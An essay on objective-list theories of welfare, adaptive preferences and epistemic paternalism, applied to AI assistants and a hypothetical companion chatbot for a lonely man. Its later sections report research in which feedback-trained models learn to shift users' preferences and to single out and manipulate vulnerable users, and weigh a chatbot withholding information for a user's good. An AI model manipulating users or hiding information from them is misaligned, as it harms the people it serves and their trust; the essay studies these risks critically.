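A list of goods could record its authors' tastes and still be correct. If rich people had been the first to believe that brushing prevents tooth decay, and had believed it mainly because their friends did, brushing would still prevent decay. If origins like that refuted theories, desire theories of welfare would be refuted too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desire theories owe their current dominance to the rise of welfare economics, because economists found pleasure hard to measure and could infer people's preferences from their choices.

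A list's origins do affect how far we should trust its authors, who have little to go on except their own considered judgment. Suppose we are undecided about whether chamber music benefits everyone, and a professor who loves it says that it does. If professors like her would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, her opinion should raise our confidence only from 50% to 53%. Nine more professors would add little if they all came to love chamber music in the same kind of home. Agreement from a bus driver who dislikes chamber music would be stronger evidence. If he would say that it benefits everyone 60% of the time when this was true and 10% of the time when it was false, his opinion should raise our confidence from 50% to 86%.

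The fact that a list ranks lives does not show that it is false either, since every theory of welfare ranks them. A hedonist thinks that someone in constant pain has a worse life than someone who is comfortable, and doesn't mean this as an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a theory could be "both élitist and true". The complaint is much more serious if the list is false, because the company is then rating karaoke singers' lives lower without good reason.

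Badhwar adds that judging someone's life differs from telling them your judgment, which would usually be presumptuous. This distinction is a better defense for a philosopher than for a company whose assistant suggests string quartets every week, because the suggestions reveal the company's judgment to the user.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill tried to rank pleasures without relying on his own taste. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it. If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill expected the judges to favor pleasures of the intellect, imagination and moral feeling over those of the body.

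It is hard to decide who has experienced both pleasures well enough to compare them. A concertgoer who once heard karaoke in a hotel bar may think she knows both, while a karaoke regular who found a quartet dull may be told that he has not yet learned to listen. If only people who come to enjoy quartets count as having experienced them, quartets will always rank higher. Mill also said that people who know both and choose the lower pleasure have often lost the capacity for the higher one. He may have been right about some of them, but this explanation lets educated judges discount almost anyone who disagrees with them.

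The philosopher L. W. Sumner asks who should decide whether a life is valuable if the person living it does not. Badhwar answers that anyone who knows the objective standards can judge. That is true if such standards exist, but it does not help us find the people who know them. Mill's test would be fairer if someone decided, before hearing any verdicts, how much experience of each pleasure a judge needs.

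### Class and taste

Much of the support for the claim that lists of goods record their authors' tastes comes from *Distinction* (1979), by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He relied mainly on a questionnaire that 1,217 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town answered in the 1960s. The questions covered music, painting, food, clothes, furniture and which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Manual workers tended to choose *The Blue Danube* over Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while university teachers and artists were far more likely to choose the Bach. People with little schooling favored photographs of sunsets or a first communion, while those with more schooling were readier to say that cabbages or tree bark could make a beautiful picture.

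Bourdieu concluded that taste follows education and upbringing, and that people use it to set themselves apart from those below them. Schools and museums then treat the dominant class's taste as good taste. This is a reason to distrust a professor who puts Bach on a list of goods for everyone. But Bourdieu's survey measured what people liked, not how well their lives went. Schooling may give people access to a real benefit, in which case the unfairness lies in who gets the schooling.

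Educated taste has also changed. In *Changing Highbrow Taste* (1996), the sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that people who liked classical music and opera had become more likely to enjoy popular genres too. They called this a shift from the snob to the "omnivore". Also in 1996, Bethany Bryson found that highly educated Americans disliked fewer kinds of music overall, but the kinds they still rejected, such as heavy metal and gospel, tended to be those whose fans had the least education.

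A cultural omnivore who wrote a list of goods today might well include karaoke. She might also include variety, and design an assistant that keeps urging users to try new things. A man who has happily listened to the same six country albums for thirty years could reasonably call that urging elitist too.

### Friendship on the list, opera off it

One reply is to keep the list general. Rice lists goods as broad as loving relationships and achievement. A person can have friends without a particular education, and can achieve something by building a cabinet or coaching a softball team.

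Badhwar thinks the charge of elitism is fair only against lists that demand a high degree of intellectual or cultural achievement. She quotes Arneson's description of a good life, which includes "significant achievement in art or culture or systematic scientific understanding". That sounds like a life a professor would choose, though Arneson also includes pleasure, friendship and love. Badhwar's own theory requires only that people think for themselves and care about the truth, which she says anyone capable of well-being can do. Some people find this easier than others, but some are also born more cheerful, and that doesn't lead people to call happiness elitist.

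Her reply answers the objection about class better than the one about culture. For example, a woman who lets her parents choose her husband, as her sisters did, may not see thinking for herself about marriage as part of a good life.

A very general list gives an assistant little guidance. If the list contains only "friendship", someone or something still has to turn that into a suggestion for the lonely man, and a choir, a bowling league and a mosque suit different people. The authors' tastes can affect that suggestion even if the list itself is free of them.

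### Nussbaum's list and its critics

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum defended her list of ten capabilities against the charge of Western bias. She pointed out that cultures contain dissenters, so a man who says education for girls is foreign to his village may not be speaking for the girls. She also stated the items broadly so that each society could fill in the details, and she changed the list after talking with people in India.

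The philosopher Alison Jaggar accepted much of this but argued in *Reasoning about Well-Being* (2006) that Nussbaum justified the list chiefly by her own considered judgments. Nussbaum consulted other people's desires, but she also decided which were informed enough to count. If a poor woman told her that taking part in politics did not matter, Nussbaum could attribute the answer to deprivation and leave the list unchanged. Jaggar's criticism shows that agreement with the list is weak evidence when its author can set disagreement aside, though it does not show that any item is wrong.

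Amartya Sen, who developed the capability approach before Nussbaum, declined to fix a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he objected to a single permanent list that theorists choose without public discussion. He accepted lists made for particular purposes, and had helped to create the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms matter too much to leave open, since a public discussion dominated by men might leave out women's safety.

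An AI company cannot fully follow Sen, because it has to train its assistant on something. But it could use different lists for a tutor and a companion, publish them, and treat them as open to challenge. It would then need to say whose challenges could change them.

### What people in different countries value

Agreement among people with very different backgrounds would be better evidence for a list than agreement among professors. The largest relevant project is the Global Flourishing Study, which Harvard and Baylor researchers run with Gallup and the Center for Open Science. According to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), the study follows about 200,000 people over several years in 22 countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Japan, Nigeria and Sweden.

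Participants rate their happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and finances. In the first wave, Indonesians had the highest average flourishing score and Japanese participants the lowest. Several rich countries scored well on financial security but less well on meaning. Some differences may reflect how people use rating scales, since Japanese respondents often avoid the extremes.

We cannot tell from these results whether the list is complete, because the researchers chose the questions. A participant who thinks honoring ancestors matters most can only rate how she is doing on what the researchers asked about.

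Open questions avoid this problem. In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies what makes their lives meaningful, and let them answer in their own words. Family was the most common answer in 14 of the 17. In the other three, it was material well-being (South Korea), health (Spain) and society (Taiwan). About 15% of Americans mentioned religion, compared with 5% or fewer everywhere else. Answers from countries outside this group, such as Nigeria or Indonesia, might have been quite different.

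The evidence therefore supports the claim that people in many places recognize close relationships as a good, while the importance they give religion varies a great deal even among rich countries. But wide agreement gives a company the least justification for promoting a good to someone who disagrees. The fact that nearly everyone wants friends is some evidence that friends are good for people, but it is weaker evidence that they are good for a man who has tried having them and prefers his own company.

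### Who wrote the Flourishing AI Benchmark

In July 2025, Hilliard and colleagues turned a list of goods into a test for language models. Most of the researchers work at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organizations, or at Valkyrie Intelligence. Contributors also came from Biblica, which publishes Bibles.

Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five of them because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added the sixth, financial stability, because it helps people keep the others. The benchmark adds faith as the seventh. The reasons given are research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, showing that people with an active church life tend to do better in other areas, and the argument that faith is central to the lives of millions.

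VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a main component of it. The Barna finding fits his view at least as well as that of Hilliard and colleagues. They also cite evidence that retired people report more happiness, but nobody has proposed retirement as a dimension of flourishing. Their appeal to what believers care about is a better argument, but it supports including the item only for believers.

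The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a fixed correct answer, and language models acting as experts grade the rest. Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models.

| Dimension | Main source of the fixed-answer questions | Average score | Score of OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Multiple-choice moral scenarios | 58 | 87 |
| Relationships | Sociology questions and a therapists' practice exam | 67 | 79 |
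| Happiness | Questions a language model wrote from a paper on flourishing | 65 | 68 |
| Meaning | Philosophy questions | 56 | 66 |
| Health | Anatomy, medicine and nutrition questions | 72 | 83 |
| Finances | Personal finance quizzes | 81 | 88 |
| Faith | Questions on world religions | 35 | 43 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so one low score lowers it sharply. The best model, o3, scored 72, below the target of 90. Without faith, the same calculation gives it 78, so the decision to add that one item lowered its score by about six points.

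The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of dimensions. A model loses points for meaning if it does badly on academic philosophy, even if it is good at helping a widower find a reason to get up in the morning. The cause seems to have been convenience, though the result looks like the bias that critics of lists suspect. Hilliard and colleagues say the mix of questions mainly reflects which datasets were readily available.

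*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, presents a different test, which sorts behavior into physical, psychological and social domains. In 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, support for users' own learning was a common weakness. The models' rankings depended on how the researchers weighted the measures. A company that wants to advertise its model as good for people can therefore choose a list on which the model does well.

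### Whose values the models express

Written rules for AI models face the same charge. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor whom Lawfare now lists as a member of Anthropic's staff, calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively" WEIRD, an acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. He points to its emphasis on privacy, self-determination and individual well-being, whereas many ethical traditions put family or collective harmony first. He notes that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral. He criticizes where the constitution's values come from, but does not argue that autonomy is bad for people in Riyadh.

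Researchers have also measured the values that models express. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Tao and colleagues in which the values of five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is newer work that looks for differences within countries. The researchers put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models' answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people.

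The gaps between groups were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who felt most comfortable on their income matched the models 0.039 better than those who found it hardest to get by, or about four-tenths of a step on a question with ten possible answers. Swedes matched the models 0.09 better than Bulgarians. Questions on gender equality and homosexuality may explain part of the pattern. People on farms or in the countryside matched better than city dwellers, which does not fit a simple explanation based on urban elites.

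Answers to a survey may differ from the advice a user gets. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, posing as users from ten countries. Other models rated how individualist the advice was on a five-point scale. On average, it was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey in the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models relied on an old stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

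These numbers need some caution because a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. Jeripity Venkata compared ratings of advice with survey answers about, for example, whether divorce is justifiable. The advice for Germans was also 0.68 points more individualist than German survey answers, so the gap is not simply between Western and other values. The differences between topics are easier to interpret. The models favored independence most strongly on marriage and women's careers, but they were more deferential than expected from the surveys on whether to challenge a manager.

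Models also show something like the taste that Bourdieu described. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred. Given a choice between a critics' favorite with modest ticket sales and a box-office hit that critics had ignored, the models chose the critics' film 66% to 88% of the time. Larger models did so more often than smaller ones from the same company.

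Snobbery explains only part of this. Ratings by ordinary users of the film site IMDb predicted the models' choices better than anything else in the analysis, and most of the hits' disadvantage disappeared once Jee and Shaw controlled for those ratings and the films' age and visibility. The models also ranked films very differently when asked to recommend one to a general audience, so a user who just wants something to watch may never encounter their preference for Bengali cinema of the 1950s.

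Some critics think models are biased against religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to everyday moral questions. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that, for questions about grief, people expected it 59% of the time and models mentioned it 16% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the typical gap, because Wingate and colleagues picked the 150 questions with the largest mismatch out of 343. But they scored the models leniently, giving full credit for any mention of prayer, meditation or a religious leader. A model that suggests a friend or a therapist to a grieving Baptist, but never a pastor, offers a narrower range of help than many of its users would.

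### Who should choose the goods

A company could ask the public what to include. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with those in Anthropic's own version. This suggests that staff and the public would choose differently, although all the participants were American. Voting counts the opinions people already have, whereas Sen wanted discussion that might change them. A majority can also overlook a good that matters to only a few people.

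Communities could instead write their own lists. Laukkonen and colleagues favor "many legitimate centers of oversight" over a single one. Gloo has done something like this with a version of its benchmark that grades answers by a Christian worldview. All 36 models in Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) scored lower on this version than on the general one. The gap was 4 to 19 points for the models Gloo singles out. On average, scores fell by 30 points for faith and 6 points for health.

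A list written for one community is not meant to suit everyone, so outsiders have much less reason to call it elitist. Members of the community can still object on those grounds. Catholics, Baptists and Quakers disagree about what a Christian life requires, and someone at Gloo has to decide what its expert graders look for. Gloo also has a product to sell, and when it launched the Christian benchmark, it said that its own specially trained models beat others by more than 30 points on faith.

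Users could also choose a framework themselves by stating it in the prompt. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) tested 46 models and found that scores on ethics changed significantly when the prompt added "according to Christianity". A Muslim student could ask for advice that takes her faith seriously without waiting for a company to revise its list of goods.

The assistant should not guess her values from her background, though. In the European study, a person's country and 15 social characteristics explained only 28% to 43% of the variation in how closely individuals matched a model. People with the same nationality, income and religion still differ a great deal, and Jeripity Venkata's result for Japan shows how a guess based on nationality can be wrong. Asking the lonely man what he wants from his evenings would avoid relying on either the company's tastes or a stereotype.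 But he can only name things he knows about, and he may leave out friendship because he stopped expecting it years ago.

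## When what people ask for reflects what they were denied

A man who stopped expecting friends years ago may tell a chatbot that he wants only an evening's conversation with it, and he may well mean it. But if he would want friends had they ever seemed possible, his answer may reflect what he has gone without more than what is good for him. Adaptive preferences of this kind are a problem for the view that an assistant should simply do what its user asks, though they also offer a tempting justification to anyone who would like to overrule him.

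### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he argued that such changes in preference happen through a causal process that the person neither controls nor notices. He contrasted the resulting preferences with autonomous ones, which people have reflected on and chosen, or at least endorsed.

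Elster distinguished adaptation from learning through experience, deliberately training oneself to want less, and being manipulated by someone else. Someone who moves to the city and learns from experience to dislike it will probably go on disliking it, whereas someone with an adaptive preference likes the city while living there and the country after moving back. As a test, Elster proposed that if you are free to do something and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped your wish to do it.

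Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, replies that Elster's account treats too many changes in desire as suspect. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish and are probably better off. Nussbaum gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and most men who are five feet four give up on professional basketball. All of them adjusted their desires to what they could get, as the fox did when he decided the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Nussbaum thinks such adjustments are regrettable only when people stop wanting something they have a right to, such as political equality under feudalism. Elster's account of how desires change cannot identify those cases, so she thinks he needs a theory of which goods are central to a human life.

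### The widows of Singur

Amartya Sen's examples include people who never wanted what they were denied. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, observes that deprived people may not know that things could change, or may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies, because wanting only what seems feasible spares them frustration. Anyone who measures welfare by happiness or satisfied desires will conclude that an underfed but contented woman is doing well, but Sen thinks she is still deprived.

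His best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health ran in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reports that nearly half of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two ratings. Yet widows in India tended to have especially poor nutrition and health. If these widows were as unwell as the widowers, about 19 in 20 of the unwell widows did not say so.

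That condition is far from certain. Nussbaum, who retells the example, relies on what is generally true of Indian widows and cites no medical examinations of the women who answered. The widows may also have been younger on average, since girls often married much older men. Nussbaum adds that privilege can distort answers too, because a widower who has lost the person who looked after him may complain more than his health warrants. The gap therefore does not show how much the women understated their health problems and how much the men overstated theirs.

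The Singur answers also describe people's health rather than their wants. A widow who considers a constant cough normal might still accept medicine if offered it. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against trusting people's ratings of their own lives than against granting their requests. An AI company that judges its companion chatbot by asking users how satisfied they are could repeat the mistake Sen describes, even if it interprets every request correctly.

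### Three accounts of what has gone wrong

Philosophers disagree about what makes an adaptive preference suspect. On an origin account, such as Elster's, the problem is how the person came to have it. On an autonomy account, the problem is that the person has never examined it, or would not stand by it after doing so. On a well-being account, the problem is that the person is settling for too little of something that is in fact good.

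The accounts lead to different conclusions. Jayamma, a woman in Nussbaum's book, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. The table compares her with two other people.

| Preference | Origin account | Autonomy account | Well-being account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short man loses interest in playing professional basketball | Suspect, if it happened without his noticing | Fine, if he stands by it on reflection | Fine |
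| Jayamma accepts lower pay than men | Fine on Elster's version, if she never hoped for more | Suspect, if she has never examined it | Suspect |
| A hermit chooses solitude after years of thought | Fine | Fine | Suspect, if friendship is on the list |

An autonomy account is attractive partly because it needs no list of goods. Arneson's earlier, preference-based theory relied on a test of this kind, based on what people would want after calm, well-informed deliberation. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, he came to see that injustice might damage someone so badly that she would endorse her stunted wants even with all the facts and a clear head. The test would then imply that she has a good life, and this was another reason he gave up the theory.

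The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more thorough procedure. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects repeatedly on the facts, without pressure or evaluative language. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up fatherless during the Depression and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt expected such an exaggerated desire to weaken once the man became aware of its cause. Nussbaum answers that nobody can call the desire exaggerated without some view of how much money ought to matter.

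Khader raises a different worry in *Adaptive Preferences*, that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy makes us especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. A woman whom others regard as incapable of choosing has little chance of correcting them, but if their concern is only that she gets too little to eat, she may still be the best judge of why and of what would help. Khader therefore favors a well-being account, one that allows for different cultures' views of a good life.

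But a well-being account brings back the elitism charge. To say that a man settles for too little friendship, someone must first decide that friendship is good for him and roughly how much is enough. Whoever writes the list of goods could then attribute any disagreement to deprivation, as Jaggar complained that Nussbaum could.

Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) reduces this danger by applying the idea only to basic flourishing. For Khader, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, was formed under conditions unfavorable to flourishing, and would probably change after scrutiny and under better conditions. Adequate food is hard to dismiss as a professor's taste. Friendship is probably basic enough to qualify too, but the ability to write a good university essay may not be.

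### Mistaking a good life for a resigned one

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that people often misuse the idea of adaptation against disabled people. Many disabled people say that their disability does not make their lives worse, and some value it. Others reply that these people have merely adapted. Barnes objects that critics can say this only if they already know that disability is bad for these people, whose own testimony is among the best evidence about whether it is.

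The same reasoning would let us dismiss a gay man in a hostile town who says he is glad to be gay. His life may be harder than his straight neighbors', but the hostility could explain that. On Barnes's argument, some contented people may still have adapted to deprivation, but an outsider needs evidence of the deprivation beyond the outsider's own reluctance to live that way. The poor nutrition and health of Indian widows give Sen at least some evidence of that kind.

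In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), H. E. Baber offers a simpler explanation of many standard cases: people may be making the best of bad options without having changed what they want. Jayamma may have calculated that she would lose her job if she protested. She would take equal pay if somebody offered it. A desire theorist can then say that Jayamma is badly off because she is not getting what she wants. Sen's objection to measuring welfare by satisfied desires would not apply to her.

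Baber's explanation works less well for some women Nussbaum met near Mahabubnagar in Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. After a government program raised the subject, they protested to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said, "We are cleaner now." She met them after the program had begun, so the evidence of what they thought before it relies partly on hindsight. Their earlier view may also have been due largely to a lack of information, since they had known no other way to live.

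Critics can call any preference they dislike adaptive. One may apply the label to a woman who gives up work to raise children, and another to a woman who works eighty hours a week because everyone at her firm does. The label means little unless the critic can say what would show it was wrong. The best evidence against it would be that the person had a real chance of the alternative, knew what it was like, and turned it down. Khader accepts that a theory must avoid confusing adaptation with cultural difference or a sensible response to bad conditions, and recommends looking for structural barriers.

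### What a suspect preference permits

Suppose the lonely man's contentment really is adaptive. That makes it weaker evidence that he is better off alone, but it gives no evidence that a choir would suit him. He also keeps his rights. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage, partly because she thought women had to put up with abuse. The police would have had good reason to stop her husband, because he was violating her rights, but a relative would have had no right to lock her up until she agreed to leave.

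Nussbaum's own argument is about which preferences should count when a society chooses the basic principles for its political institutions. A law that guarantees women equal pay can be justified even if some women have never asked for it. But the law does not require Jayamma to demand a raise, and it does not entitle a company to keep pressing her until she does.

Undoing an adaptation can also hurt people. Sen's point about frustration implies that reviving a person's old wish without making it attainable may leave them less happy and no better off. Nussbaum calls it progress when people realize they have a right to better treatment, even before they get it. That is plausible when their anger can help them get a water supply, but there is no authority that a lonely man could petition for friends.

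Widening someone's options is the safest response because it does not require a correct diagnosis. If Baber is right about the man, he will take a good new option, and a contented hermit can ignore it. Information helps only people who lack it, though who provides it can matter as much as its content. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made videos with the Self Employed Women's Association in Ahmedabad, said that poor women who saw others like themselves working in health care concluded that they could learn to do that work too.

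Asking people can reveal obstacles that no outsider would guess, but their answers may reflect the same low expectations as the original request. Anyone who overrides a request most needs to judge correctly beforehand whether deprivation shaped it, because later gratitude is doubtful evidence here too. Nussbaum considers it relevant that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to return to their old way of life. But she also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you have it.

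When a preference looks like an adaptation to deprivation, Khader proposes starting a conversation with the person who holds it. She asks development workers to assume that people generally want to flourish, so a woman who seems to act against her own interests probably faces some barrier or trade-off. The worker and the woman then try to work out what is wrong and what might help, and they may find that the worker's idea of a good life is mistaken. This takes time and works only if the worker is willing to drop the original plan.

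The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash considers how easily concern about people adapting their wants to what they were denied could turn into paternalism. Sugden had worried that Sen's approach would let theorists set aside what people want. In *Sugden's Critique of Sen's Capability Approach and the Dangers of Libertarian Paternalism* (2011), Qizilbash defends Sen, whose approach gives a central place to freedom, and sees more danger in libertarian paternalism. His defense applies to a government that expands people's opportunities, but it would not cover a company that cited Sen to justify locking a user out of an app.

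### What a chatbot could learn about the lonely man

A companion chatbot that stores past conversations might detect a pattern like that of the fox in the sour grapes fable. In January, a man says he misses singing with other people. In March, he says the last bus leaves before choir rehearsal ends. In May, he says choirs are full of show-offs. The order of these remarks suggests that he adapted his preferences to what was available to him. But he may have got a lift to a rehearsal in April and found the singers to be show-offs, in which case his opinion comes from experience.

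The chatbot could ask whether he went and tell him that a member of the choir drives home past his street. If his interest revives once the obstacle is gone, Elster's account fits him well, and Baber's may too, since he may have wanted to go all along. Either way, the offer has helped. If he still says no, the chatbot cannot tell whether he truly doesn't want to go or gave up so long ago that one lift makes no difference. A man who has been isolated since childhood may never have expressed an earlier wish that would show his preferences had changed.

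The chatbot also gets an unrepresentative picture of his life, because he talks to it at night, when he is alone, and it may know nothing about the neighbor he has breakfast with. It could mistake a housebound man's close friendships online for a poor substitute, which is the error Barnes describes. It could also mistake a man exhausted by two jobs for one who has stopped caring about people. Asking "Would you want more company if it were easy?" distinguishes what he wants from what prevents him from having it better than asking whether he is happy.

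Even a fairly accurate system would often be wrong. Suppose 1,000 users say they are content alone, and 200 of them have adapted to isolation. A system that correctly identifies 70% of those 200, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 800, will flag 300 people, 160 of them (53%) wrongly. Answering one tactful question from the chatbot would take those 160 people a few seconds, but if it cut off their evening conversations, they would lose something they value because of a mistake they may have no way to correct.

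### Chatbots that change what their users want

The chatbot may also change the man's preferences in undesirable ways while trying to satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed while an AI serves them. That assumption is reasonable for a burger order but much less so for a year of nightly conversations. Designers can allow for learning by aiming at what a user would want with more information, but that does not help if the man drifts toward caring less about people without becoming better informed.

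An invented example shows why. Suppose human company makes up 60% of what the man wants from his evenings, and conversation with the chatbot makes up 40%. The chatbot satisfies 30% of the first want, by helping him arrange things, and 90% of the second. Its satisfaction score is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it gets better at helping him meet people and satisfies 50% of the first want, the score rises to 0.66. If instead his wants shift to 20% human company and 80% chatbot conversation, the score rises to 0.78, although the chatbot has not improved at anything. Training that rewards the score will favor whatever behavior produces that shift, even if no one at the company intends it.

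Carroll and colleagues made a general version of this argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They showed mathematically that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each one either permitted undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious.

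The risk may be greatest for users who are easiest to influence. Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Simulated users are simpler than real ones, but the result suggests a company could test its chatbot on typical customers and miss what it does to an isolated man.

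Preferences that an AI has shaped do not fit neatly into Elster's scheme. The fox gave up on grapes he could not reach, but the man may have been able to make friends all along. His preferences may also have changed without anyone setting out to manipulate him. Still, he may be as unaware of the cause as the fox was, and his contentment is just as poor a guide to whether the chatbot has been good for him.

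One proposed safeguard is "bounded influence", which limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests representing preferences as probabilities, measuring how far they move, and limiting the change both at each step and over the whole period. Suppose the chance that the man would choose people over the chatbot on a free evening starts at 60% and falls by 4 percentage points a month. A limit of 5 points a month would never stop this, but the decline would exceed a total limit of 20 points in the sixth month.

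The limits apply to change that the system causes, so a company would need to know how the man's preferences would have developed without it. Comparing him with similar people who do not use the chatbot would give only a rough estimate. The right comparison also depends on context. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a system used for education might be compared with a human tutor, whose pupils are supposed to change.

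A limit on change also protects whatever preference the man started with. If he had given up on people and began at 10%, a chatbot that helped him want company again and reach 60% would break the same 20-point limit. *Constructive Alignment* focuses most on shifts that leave people worse off, but someone would have to decide whether this one did. The company could let the man set the limit himself, but his current expectations would shape his choice.

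## Withholding, ordering and framing information for the user's good

An assistant can also affect what people do by deciding what to tell them. Suppose the lonely man's chatbot finds that the choir has a waiting list. It predicts that he would wrongly conclude he has no chance of a place, so it doesn't mention the list. This leaves all his options open but limits what he knows about them. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means controlling the information a person gets, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs.

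### Keeping evidence from juries

Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with an example from the courts. American judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge may therefore keep a burglary defendant's earlier convictions from the jurors, who might treat them as nearly conclusive. Goldman argued that people can sometimes get closer to the truth by knowing less. *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes the natural rule he was rejecting, which is that anyone who controls the evidence for someone else's decision should supply everything relevant that they can easily provide.

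A judge may exclude evidence to focus jurors' attention as well as to prevent bias. In *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008) modeled jurors for whom processing evidence takes effort. In their model, excluding some items can make verdicts more accurate because jurors then concentrate on more informative ones. A patient reading a leaflet that lists forty side effects may similarly struggle to focus on the most informative ones.

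Ahlstrom-Vij gave the idea its fullest defense in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argues that people are prone to bias but overrate their own reasoning, so they can see why others need help with it but not why they need it themselves. Many who need help will therefore decline it if it is optional.

Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* sets out Ahlstrom-Vij's definition. An act is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or understand. Two further conditions determine whether it is justified. The burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that "it is highly likely that everyone does or will benefit", compared with the alternatives. The alignment condition requires that other considerations, such as the person's happiness, either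 favor the interference or are neutral.

Withholding evidence from juries fits this definition less well than it first seems to. Jackson points out in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that judges exclude evidence largely to free the innocent and convict the guilty, so improving the jurors' beliefs is mostly a means to that. Bernal and Axtell (2020) add in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people who agree to serve as jurors accept that the court will withhold some things. Someone who asks an assistant about a lump in her neck has not agreed to have information withheld.

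### Better beliefs or a better life

Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why improving people's beliefs would justify interfering with them. If better beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is only a form of ordinary paternalism, which sometimes favors making people's beliefs worse. For example, telling patients about a drug's side effects can cause those effects (the nocebo effect). An assistant that cared only about welfare would then have a reason to withhold that information, and perhaps to lie.

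Even if better beliefs matter for their own sake, Bullock doubts that they matter enough to justify paternalism. She imagines playing physics lectures to a sleeping person so that they absorb quantum mechanics. The person has no interest in the subject and gains nothing from it beyond the knowledge itself. Bullock thinks they could rightly complain, even though they would wake up better informed.

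Bullock also argues that the alignment condition rules out far too much. Interfering with a competent adult's inquiry always overrides their authority over their own affairs, so there is always a reason against it. She would weigh the reasons for and against instead. In her example, Daphne takes a test for the gene behind Tay-Sachs disease, becomes pregnant, and decides that she no longer wants the result. Her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the gene and that she is worrying for nothing. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm. On this view, giving people unwanted information can be paternalistic too.

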